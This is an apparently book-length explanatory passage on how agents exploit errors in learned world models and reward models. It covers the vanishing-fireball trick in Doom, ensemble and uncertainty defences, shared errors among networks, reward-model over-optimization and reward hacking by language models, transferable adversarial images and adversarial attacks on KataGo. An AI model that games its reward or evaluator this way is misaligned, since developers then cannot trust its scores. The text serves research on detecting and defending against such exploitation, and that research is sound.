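Before the search begins, engineers could use robustness analysis to compare the models on a limited set of transitions and test the ones that matter most. They could then let the planner use only those. By the exploitability theorem, some reversals would almost certainly remain. The safe horizon would limit their size, provided that the agent can't leave the permitted transitions and the engineers know the size of the largest error among them.

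## What do agents do to the learned models they are trained in?

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room in the shooter game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

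Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together the networks had about 6 million parameters. The agent's policy, which had only 1,088 parameters, then trained entirely inside these predictions, without playing the real game. A search algorithm tried many settings of the policy's parameters and moved toward those that kept the agent alive longest.

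The world model had learned that walls stop the agent and that fireballs keep flying, but it couldn't keep track of how many monsters there were. In early experiments, the search found a policy that moved in such a way that the monsters in the model never fired during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved so that it disappeared. The trick doesn't exist in the real game. (*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".)

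Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that the policy could also read the internal state of the predicting network, like a player who can see the game engine's memory. This access made flaws easier to find.

### Adding randomness

To fix this, they made the model less predictable. The network assigns probabilities to several possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often the unlikely ones occur. If the network gives a new fireball a 10% chance, the model produces one 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 1.3, and about one time in 3.5 billion at 0.1.

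Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures, then averaged its score over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions score 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

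At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy then gets a perfect score, so the search has nothing to select for. The policy that made fireballs vanish is a clearer case of exploitation, because the search had to find the flaw.

At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs move more erratically than in the real game, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. This model is less realistic, but it produced the best policy, probably because a trick that depends on exact predictions rarely works when the predictions vary. At 1.3, the policy's score in the real game was lower but much more consistent.

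Finding the right temperature required testing agents in the real game. An engineer who chose it by the score in the model would have picked 0.1, which had the worst score of the five temperatures in the real game.

### Training against several models

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem in simulated robots that swim, hop and run. In each round, the current policy collected a few thousand steps of data in the simulator, neural networks trained on all the data so far, and the policy then trained on the networks' predictions. With a single network, the swimming robot's predicted return rose during policy training while its actual return fell.

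The usual safeguards against overfitting weren't enough. Testing a network on held-out data measures how well it predicts situations like those in the data, but the policy moves toward situations where data are scarce.

Kurutach and colleagues therefore trained several networks on the same data, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state. After every five policy updates, they checked whether at least 70% of the networks predicted that the policy had improved, and ended the round if it kept failing this check.

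The maze with the false gap shows what each part does. Suppose that one of several models has the gap, and let p be the chance that this model makes the next prediction. An agent that keeps pushing at the wall gets through on each try with probability p, so the predicted return of the shortcut is

0.81p/(0.1 + 0.9p)

The shortcut's return is 0.81 with one model, 0.58 with five and 0.43 with ten, while the detour's is 0.53, so the shortcut still wins with five models but loses with ten. The 70% check rejects the shortcut even with five models, because it beats the detour in only one of them. But if every model has the gap, the shortcut keeps its return of 0.81, beats the detour in all of them and passes the check.

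In the experiments, performance kept improving as the number of networks rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the harder tasks. Using the mean or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting, and on one running task performance fell again later in training. This may be because an average is still a single set of predictions, with errors that a policy can learn to rely on.

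Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the policy's actual return. This was too cautious, because the robot explored less and the networks got poorer data. A policy that exploits an error in the model and then fails in the simulator still produces data about that error. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model only once, so data from their agent's failures could not correct it.

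Ensembles also help when an agent plans instead of training a policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicted a probability distribution over next states. To score a sequence of actions, the planner ran 20 imagined rollouts spread over the networks and averaged their rewards, which reduces the effect of an error that only one network makes.

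The full method did best on three of four tasks. A single network that predicted probabilities came second overall, ahead of an ensemble of networks that each predicted one state. So part of the benefit came from modeling randomness within each network rather than from comparing networks.

Mixing the networks has a drawback too. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rollouts make the world look more random than it is, because they treat disagreement between the networks as randomness in the world. In a simple random walk, the imagined paths spread out much more than the real ones.

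### Keeping rollouts short

In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed MBPO, a method that limits how long errors can build up. Each imagined rollout starts from a state the agent really visited and stops after a few steps. The policy can still learn to plan for the long term, because the agent also learns to estimate how much reward will follow from the state where the rollout stops.

A formula that Frauenknecht and colleagues give shows why this helps. It limits how far the predicted return can exceed the actual one. If the model can be wrong by up to δ at each step and later rewards count fully, the limit for a rollout of n steps is proportional to

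δ(1 + 2 + … + n) = δn(n + 1)/2

because an error at one step affects all the later ones. This is 15δ for 5 steps and 1,275δ for 50, so a rollout ten times as long allows 85 times as much overestimation. But short rollouts can make an agent short-sighted, and they don't remove errors close to real states. The false gap is one step from a cell that the agent visits, so a two-step rollout from the start already crosses it.

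*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a case with little sign of exploitation. Its planner takes five action sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that raises its predicted return. Like other forms of model predictive control, it replans after every action. In tests on a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright, the predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones when the planner looked 15 steps ahead.

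Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon and the constant replanning explain this. A weak search may be another reason, since the planner queried its model 75 times per decision, while two of the planners they compared it with did so 120,000 times. The result comes from one task and three training runs. On some other tasks, looking further ahead or adjusting the plans more times made the results worse, and they think errors in the model may be the cause.

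### Avoiding places where the models disagree

Some agents have to learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more data. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, make these agents avoid situations where the model is uncertain.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

penalized reward = r − λu

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is a number that the engineer chooses. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 4, while another has a predicted return of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, their scores are 6 and 7.5, so the safer plan wins. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.75, and the riskier plan wins.

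MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses a version of this rule that stops the rollout if any two networks' predictions are too far apart. In the maze, a single network that disagrees about the gap is enough to stop the rollout there. The imagined shortcut then never reaches the goal, so the planner takes the detour.

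MOReL and MOPO both apply Levins's rule by relying on the model where its variants agree. MOPO does so more loosely than MOReL, because it measured uncertainty by the largest variance that any one network predicted. Levins, however, varied the assumptions of his models, while these networks differ mainly in their initial weights and samples of data. Whether their disagreement tracks their errors is a separate question.

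Herremans and colleagues added a planner to agents already trained with MBPO, to prepare them for changes in the robot, such as stiffer joints. The planner assumed that each state would turn out slightly worse than the model predicted. On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, planning improved on the original policy when rollouts stopped at disagreements. Without the stops, the agent did worse than it did without planning.

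Herremans and colleagues take this as confirmation that model exploitation is dangerous. It is reasonable evidence, but the test doesn't isolate the cause, because the stops protect against two problems. The planner's search for high scores can lead it to errors in the model, and its deliberate changes to the predicted states can produce situations the networks weren't trained on.

Too much caution can also lower an agent's scores. Spieler and Behnke added a penalty for uncertainty to the planner TD-MPC2, measuring uncertainty by how much its estimates of future reward disagreed. On eight tasks with a simulated humanoid, the average score fell from 761 to 166. Most of the fall came from one task, reaching for targets, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. The same penalty raised a second planner's scores on five of the eight tasks but nearly halved its score for reaching.

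### Repairing the model

RENEW, the method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested on mazes, tries to correct the model's errors instead of steering the agent away from them. It starts from states where the predictions of an ensemble of three networks differ most, and the model generates several possible outcomes of one action. A judge picks the most realistic outcome, and training makes the model more likely to predict it.

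The training rule treats the model's probabilities as predictions of what the judge will prefer. If the model gives a 90% chance to passing through a wall and a 10% chance to staying put, it predicts that the judge will prefer staying put only 10% of the time. When the judge does prefer staying put, this counts as a large error, and training shifts probability from passing through the wall to staying put.

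With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the accuracy of models of 10 by 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while choosing the starting states at random raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved a trained model, but random choice made it worse, apparently by overwriting correct predictions.

Models that learned from preferences alone needed about a million labels to match what other models learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, so models might need even more labels from human judges, who make mistakes.

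The 97.2% also measures prediction accuracy, not how well an agent does when it plans with the repaired model. At that accuracy, a model of a maze with 400 transitions would predict about 11 of them incorrectly, and one error can be enough to mislead a planner. The repaired model would almost certainly still have some reversed pair of policies, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that nearly all imperfect models do. RENEW looks for errors where the networks disagree, so it is likely to miss errors that they share.

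### Which errors do agents exploit?

The errors in these experiments are of at least four kinds, though some belong to more than one.

*Thin data* is the cause researchers mention most often. A network's own confidence estimates are little help in detecting it. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance a network predicts can take arbitrary values far from its training data, so it may be close to zero for a situation unlike any in that data.

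Long horizons can cause trouble even where data are plentiful, because small errors add up. Frauenknecht and colleagues' method, Infoprop, stops a rollout if any single step is too uncertain or if the total uncertainty across steps grows too large. Suppose the limits are 1 for a single step and 5 in total. A rollout with an uncertainty of 0.2 at every step then ends after 25 steps, although each step is well below the single-step limit. Researchers used Infoprop to train a small unicycle robot to race. After 11 minutes of real driving data, it substantially outperformed a conventional controller.

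*Contact and collision* are hard to predict because motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground or an arm hits a table. Many older statistical models assume that small changes in the state have small effects, which is false at the moment of contact. Neural networks can represent sudden changes, but they need the right inputs. Kurutach and colleagues left contact information out of their networks' inputs, so the inputs did not directly show whether a foot was touching the ground. Adding networks to an ensemble does not supply this information if they all lack the same input.

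*Invented and missing objects* include Ha and Schmidhuber's vanishing fireballs. Their model predicted compressed images and kept no list of objects, so nothing in its design required a fireball to persist from one frame to the next. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also mention a real accident, in which a robotaxi failed to represent a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on. This was a serious world-model error, but it isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because there is no sign that a planner's search had selected for it.

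Large video generators, which some engineers hope to use as world models, make similar mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saman Motamed and colleagues, which found that these generators still break basic rules about solid objects and their persistence. In another study, WorldModelBench, people made 67,000 annotations of generated videos. Such violations were common, and people reliably recognized them.

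These studies evaluated the videos but did not train policies in the models, so they show that exploitable errors exist but not how often an agent would find them. A 2025 study by Bingyi Kang and colleagues found that video generators tend to imitate similar cases from their training data instead of learning general physical rules. If so, their predictions are probably worst for unusual actions, which an optimizer is likely to try.

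## Does agreement in an ensemble show where a world model is right?

Suppose five networks predict how far a block will slide, and their answers are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres. If the block slides 10 centimetres, their average squared error is 2. If it slides 20, their average squared error is 102. The networks disagree by the same amount in both cases, because

average squared error = spread + (error of the average prediction)²

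and the spread, which is 2 here, doesn't depend on what the block does. Before the block moves, an engineer can calculate the spread but not the other term. Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy is therefore a bet that the error of the average is small wherever the spread is small.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) similarly splits the error of language models into a part that disagreement reveals and a part that it misses. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the missed part shrinks faster. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the revealed part by about 31% and the missed part by about 42%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of the error as models grow, at least on ordinary text that nobody has selected to fool them.

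Networks can share an error even when they are large enough to avoid it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on points from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and flattens out on the right. Regularization, which pushes networks toward simpler solutions during training, made the ensemble miss the oscillations. The networks' predictions differed very little in that region, and their noise estimates included the misfit, although the data there had almost no noise.

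### Models that work from joint angles

Disagreement between an ensemble's models has tracked their error best in low-dimensional world models, whose inputs are short lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. When they tested the ensembles on recordings of the same robots under other policies, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.82 for the runner and 0.79 for the hopper. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the cases by either quantity gives the same order, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

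Their second test came closer to model exploitation. They trained policies inside the models with no penalty for uncertainty and picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the true simulator to see what would have happened next. The correlation was still 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the runner.

These results are encouraging for methods like MOPO and MOReL, which keep policies away from situations where the ensemble disagrees. But the training in this test rewarded only high predicted returns, so it did not favor errors on which the networks agreed over other errors. A penalty for disagreement does favor them, because it reduces the reward for exploiting the other errors. Even so, the penalty seems to help overall. Lu and colleagues used disagreement as the penalty, with rollouts of 20 steps and the same settings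 for every task, and scored 43% higher on average than MOPO, although MOPO was tuned separately for each task.

Experiments on a four-legged robot give similar evidence. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found that disagreement among five predictors rose with prediction error over an imagined rollout. When the penalty for disagreement was too small, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or could not walk. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used disagreement to decide when to cut off rollouts while training a world model of the same robot. The resulting model was about as good as the comparison models, with roughly 72% less rollout computation.

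The theory behind Infoprop, which stops rollouts when uncertainty builds up, assumes that the model's average prediction has negligible bias wherever the agent uses it. To support this assumption, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) compared imagined rollouts with real ones in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and saw no substantial bias. This check is sensible, but it needs real rollouts. Infoprop itself decides where to use the model based on how much the ensemble's networks disagree, which can't reveal a bias they share.

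### A block on a slippery floor

World models that work from camera images are a harder test. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied one called DINO-WM on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A vision network trained earlier by other researchers turns each camera frame into a long list of numbers called an encoding. A second network, the predictor, predicts the next encoding from the encodings of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the robot's action.

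Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors of the same design, each with different starting weights and a different data order. Similar encodings may not mean similar block positions, so they also trained a separate network to read the block's position from an encoding. On test data, this network was accurate to 2.7 pixels, for a block 120 pixels wide. They could then compare the predictors' disagreement with the physical error, which is the distance in pixels between the block's predicted and actual positions.

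When the model predicted one step ahead under familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error. A step from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than a step from the rest about 80% of the time. But a planner has to predict many steps in a row, feeding each prediction back into the model, and by 15 steps the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

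This decline is easy to miss because error and disagreement both grow during a rollout. When all the steps are pooled, disagreement seems to predict error quite well, but Khan and Šiljak found that the step count predicts it just as well. This also weakens the evidence from the four-legged robot, where error and disagreement rose together over time. The results from training policies with different penalties are more convincing.

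They then changed the world partway through a rollout. They ran 200 pairs of rollouts. The two rollouts in each pair had the same starting point and actions, but only one included the change. They gave the predictors three real frames before each one-step prediction. The table shows the factor by which the change multiplied each quantity.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
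| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The lighting change had no effect on the physics, and its 1.04 comes from the network that reads positions, which was slightly less accurate on relit images. Yet the lighting change raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did. A shove could not be predicted in advance, but two steps after it, when the predictors' input frames included the displaced block, their disagreement had dropped to 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary rollouts went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor.

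Khan and Šiljak conclude that disagreement estimates how hard a prediction is but does not detect novelty. Disagreement tends to be high when the block moves far or turns quickly. Such motion is harder to predict and probably rarer in the training data. On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far per step, which alone would have raised disagreement. Instead, disagreement fell, even between steps in which the block moved equally far. This may be because the block often slides clear of the pusher, and an untouched block was easy to predict in training because it stayed still. They did not test this explanation.

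Lu and colleagues had also found that disagreement detected large errors better than it detected distance from the training data. This helped in their low-dimensional models, because the networks often made good predictions far from the data and a policy could safely use them. In the pushing task, however, the networks agreed even though their predictions were bad.

### Why the predictors agreed

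The encodings might have lost the signs of a slippery floor, or the predictors might not have used them. Khan and Šiljak first trained a classifier to tell the slippery floor from the normal one, using the same three encoded frames that the predictors received. Given one example of each, it picked out the slippery one about 77% of the time, so the encodings had kept at least some of the information.

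They then replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor the block typically moves 46 pixels over three frames, so this removed a lot of relevant evidence. Yet the error of the three predictors rose by less than 3%, and the error of the original DINO-WM, which other researchers had trained for much longer, fell slightly. When they instead replaced the earlier frames with frames from a different rollout, the error rose by between 6% and 65%. The predictors therefore use what earlier frames contain but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

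Training did little to make the three predictors use the block's motion. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. The friction was also the same in every recording. A predictor that ignores the block's motion therefore does well on this data and on any test data of the same kind. On a slippery floor, all three fail to predict the slide, and they agree because none of them uses the block's motion, which would indicate that it will slide.

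Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble to solve the problem. Different starting weights can change how networks extrapolate from the evidence they use, but can't make them respond to evidence that none of them uses.

The experiment covers only one task and one type of world model. It uses only three predictors, trained for about 5% as many steps as the original. Light training affects the amount of disagreement and therefore the alarm rates. It matters less for the ratios in the table, which compare each rollout with its own unchanged twin, and the original model ignored motion too. The network that reads positions was also less accurate in the live simulation than on test data. Its typical error in the simulation was 4.8 pixels, compared with a physical error of 7.9 pixels. Correcting for this made the effect of the slippery floor larger.

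A separate experiment suggests that the problem isn't confined to ready-made encodings. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model of a simulated car, including its image encoder, and then added a zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Their ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, while the prediction errors jumped and the car hit an obstacle. On a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, disagreement did detect a sudden forceful throw, which is an unusual action. It responded poorly when the researchers fed the model out-of-date camera images, which looked normal. (They propose using the observed prediction error instead, which is available only after the robot has acted.)

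These tests changed the world, whereas in model exploitation the world stays the same and the policy moves into unfamiliar situations. In another test, closer to model exploitation, Khan and Šiljak gave the predictors action sequences unlike those in the training data, as an optimizer might. After ten imagined steps, the physical error was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than with ordinary actions. Disagreement was therefore only a weak warning, even though the predictors receive the unfamiliar actions directly as input.

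### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

An imagined rollout can also become more familiar as it becomes less accurate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer, a widely used agent that learns from images and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. The study used four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, and measured disagreement among five networks trained to predict the next encoding.

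For each trained agent, they selected ten starting points with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement. They had the model predict 50 steps from each, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's predicted body positions with the simulator's. The errors grew from both kinds of starting point. Disagreement stayed low where it had started low, and where it had started high it quickly fell to the same low level, even though the predictions remained wrong.

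Some fall in disagreement was likely, because Berger and colleagues had chosen those starting points for their extreme disagreement. They also suggest that the imagined states drift toward regions that were common in training. Their plots of the rollouts seemed to show this drift, though they describe that evidence as qualitative. For instance, if a simulated runner stumbles, the model might predict that it is back in its normal stride a few steps later, while in the simulator it is still on the ground. The normal stride is common in the training data, so all five networks make similar predictions from there. In a low-dimensional model of a similar runner, an unfamiliar start instead led to unstable predictions and high disagreement.

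The drift is a particular problem for policy training. A trained agent spends much of its time doing the task well, so familiar states often have high rewards, and a rollout that drifts back to them drifts toward high rewards too. In these experiments, the imagined rollouts systematically overestimated reward, while predictions that used a fresh observation at every step were accurate. A penalty for disagreement would do little here, because disagreement is low in the states whose rewards the model overestimates.

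### Ordinary and random actions

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a third test, also with a simulated runner. Five predictors with different starting weights shared one ready-made image encoder. When the robot's actions came from the policy the researchers used for the task, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and found that disagreement became less informative as either became less familiar.

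The same predictors also shared a substantial error. Vakalis changed the robot's actions slightly and measured the effect on its speed over the next five steps, both in reality and in the model. All five predictors underestimated the size of this effect. A planner relies on such predictions to choose between actions.

Disagreement was more useful in two other kinds of world model. Across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, its rank correlation with error was 0.776 in TD-MPC2 and 0.417 in an image-based model called LeWorldModel. Vakalis also combined disagreement with a measure of how far a situation was from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking for the first five predictors but slightly worsened it for the other two models. So no simple correction seems to carry over from one model to another, and disagreement alone remains a reasonable default for ranking errors.

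The three studies compared disagreement with different kinds of error, which explains some of the differences in their results. Khan and Šiljak used physical error, Berger and colleagues used errors in body position, and the figures of 0.678 and 0.027 are for errors in the encoding. In the pushing task, disagreement ranked encoding errors much better than physical errors, so the 0.678 doesn't show that disagreement would be more useful to a robot than it was in that task, where the figure was 0.56.

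They also differ on the drift. In the pushing task, ensemble disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, with no sign that the rollouts were settling into familiar states. Vakalis found that predictions did move toward the training data and away from the real outcomes, but the full pattern the study had specified in advance did not appear. The drift may therefore depend on the type of model. Unlike DINO-WM, Dreamer learns its own encoding and carries a memory from step to step. Drift isn't needed to explain the failures in the pushing task, since ensemble disagreement can rise throughout a rollout and still be poor at showing which predictions are worst.

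### An omission that every model shares

The predictors in the pushing task resemble the early models of group selection, which agreed because they shared assumptions that made group selection look weak. In both cases, a feature of the models themselves caused the agreement.

One important difference is that a biologist can read a model's assumptions off its equations. When Levins saw that his first two models both left out genetics, he could add a third that included it. But the design of DINO-WM doesn't show that the model doesn't use the block's motion. The designers gave it three frames, presumably so that it could use motion, and an experiment was needed to show that it doesn't.

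The other difference is that the omission came from the data. Training on recordings with different amounts of friction would probably teach the predictors to use the block's motion, but Khan and Šiljak point out that anything else that stays constant in training, such as the block's weight, could cause the same problem. Scientists never remove every idealization from their models either, but they usually know which ones remain.

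Khan and Šiljak therefore suggest a check that engineers can make before relying on disagreement about some quantity, such as friction. The quantity has to be *identifiable* from what the model uses, meaning that different values of it lead to differences the model responds to. Their experiments suggest how to check this in three steps:

1. *Is the evidence in the input?* A planner that imagines a rollout from a single frame has no evidence about friction, because friction shows only in how things move.
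2. *Does the encoding preserve it?* A classifier could recognize a change in friction between pusher and block 88% of the time from the raw images, but only 60% of the time from the encodings, where guessing would give 50%.
3. *Does the predictor use it?* An engineer can remove the evidence from the input, as with the repeated frames, and see whether the predictions change.

If the answer to any of these is no, the ensemble's agreement is not evidence about that quantity. The model may even treat the quantity's effects as random. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate completely once a second is added. With only the first measurement, the overlap looks like randomness that no amount of data could remove. Similarly, a block that sometimes slides and sometimes stops would look random to a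 predictor that doesn't take motion into account.

The check also suggests that an ensemble could benefit from members with different inputs and training data. If one member used the block's motion and had learned from recordings with varied friction, it should predict that the block will keep sliding on the slippery floor while the others predict that it will stop, so disagreement would rise there. Khan and Šiljak haven't tried this, though they propose testing predictors that use the object's motion. An engineer would have to suspect that friction mattered before building such a member, and could easily overlook some other quantity that never varied in training.

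## How independent are separately trained networks?

The three predictors in the pushing task had the same design, image encoder and training recordings, so unsurprisingly they made the same mistakes. Researchers in other areas of AI have found that networks that differ much more, including networks from competing companies, also share many errors, though fewer when their differences are more fundamental.

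### Ensembles of reward models

Developers want language models to give answers that people like, but asking people about every answer would take too long. So they train a *reward model*, a network that learns from a sample of human judgements to score answers, and then optimize the language model for high scores. If they optimize for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

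Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles could prevent this. They made five reward models by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model on the same data. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers also mislabeled a quarter of the examples to imitate disagreement among people. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges.

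The five reward models were then used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. There was no over-optimization when the answers were ranked by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average did not prevent over-optimization when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also took a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers were worse.

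So even small differences in training made the errors different enough to be useful. But the stand-in for human judges was also a neural network, and any flaw it shared with the five smaller networks did not count as an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, which also gave each model a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, making 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when one of them was used to select the highest-scoring answer from a set, reward models with different pretraining gave that answer lower scores than those with the same pretraining.

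Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In a test on summarizing online posts, reward models selected summaries from a language model's output, and a larger reward model compared these with ordinary summaries from the same language model. The larger model preferred the selected summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen them, 87.3% when an ensemble of five with the same pretraining had, and 90% when the five had different pretraining.

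Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors:

- When the language model trained for helpfulness, about half its answers came out as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and people had not preferred them.
- When it trained to write good summaries, they doubled in length and copied more from the original. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the optimization exaggerated this.
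- When it trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Adding more reward models doesn't remove an error they all share, and the same is true of averaging more world models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would result from averaging all possible reward models from the same training process. The gap between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so using four times as many halves it. If the average of all possible reward models favours lists, a policy trained on a larger ensemble will produce lists more reliably.

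Recent experiments support this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on the judgements of several other models, and its scores eventually rose while its accuracy on maths problems fell. Correcting the known flaws may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of how a language model had exploited it. The language model also exploited the new version, mostly through different flaws.

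Ensembles are still better than single models. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had panels of reward models choose among a language model's answers to maths problems it rarely solved. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, to 10%.

### Why one altered image fools several classifiers

Altering a photo too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat. The altered photo often fools other classifiers too, even if the attacker knows nothing about them.

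A simplified example shows how an attack on one network can also fool another. Suppose two classifiers each give every one of 10,000 pixels a weight of +1 or −1, and label a picture a dog if the weighted sum is positive. Both give a photo of a dog a score of 40. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the first classifier's score, which falls by 100 to −60. If the second classifier has the same weight for 75% of the pixels, these changes lower its score by 75 and raise it by 25, so it ends at −10 and is wrong too. If the weights matched for only half the pixels, the changes would cancel out and the second classifier would still label the photo a dog.

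When an attack transfers, the classifiers probably rely on some of the same patterns. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these patterns are real features of the images. They altered pictures of dogs until a classifier identified them as cats, labelled them as cats, and did the same with other categories. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary photos, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs.

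Ilyas and his co-authors called these patterns *non-robust features* because they are predictive in ordinary photos but easy to change. Networks trained on similar photos tend to learn the same ones. This complicates robustness analysis, because the networks share patterns that hold in the data but stop holding once someone optimizes against them.

Engineers can discourage networks from using fragile patterns by including altered images in the training data. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues reported that networks trained this way develop very similar *representations*, the internal activity that encodes an input, even if their designs differ. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich confirmed this for ImageNet, a large standard collection of photos, using four measures of similarity. On two smaller collections, most measures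 showed no clear trend.

More surprisingly, the more robust networks agreed less often about what ordinary photos showed. This may be partly because robust training usually lowers accuracy, which leaves more room to disagree. But when Klabunde and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, agreement rose even though accuracy fell further. So networks can encode a photo in similar ways and still classify it differently. To find out whether two networks share errors, an engineer has to compare their predictions.

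### A losing pattern in Go

Go programs show that networks can share a weakness even when they perform far above human level. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding it, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo responded to the danger too late. A strong amateur player learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs.

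Different teams trained these programs, but with similar methods. The programs learned mainly from games against themselves, which probably contained few such rings. They also had the exact rules of Go, so the error was in judging which positions are good, not in predicting what a move does to the board.

KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated training against newly found attacks, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat all the defended programs most of the time.

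### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

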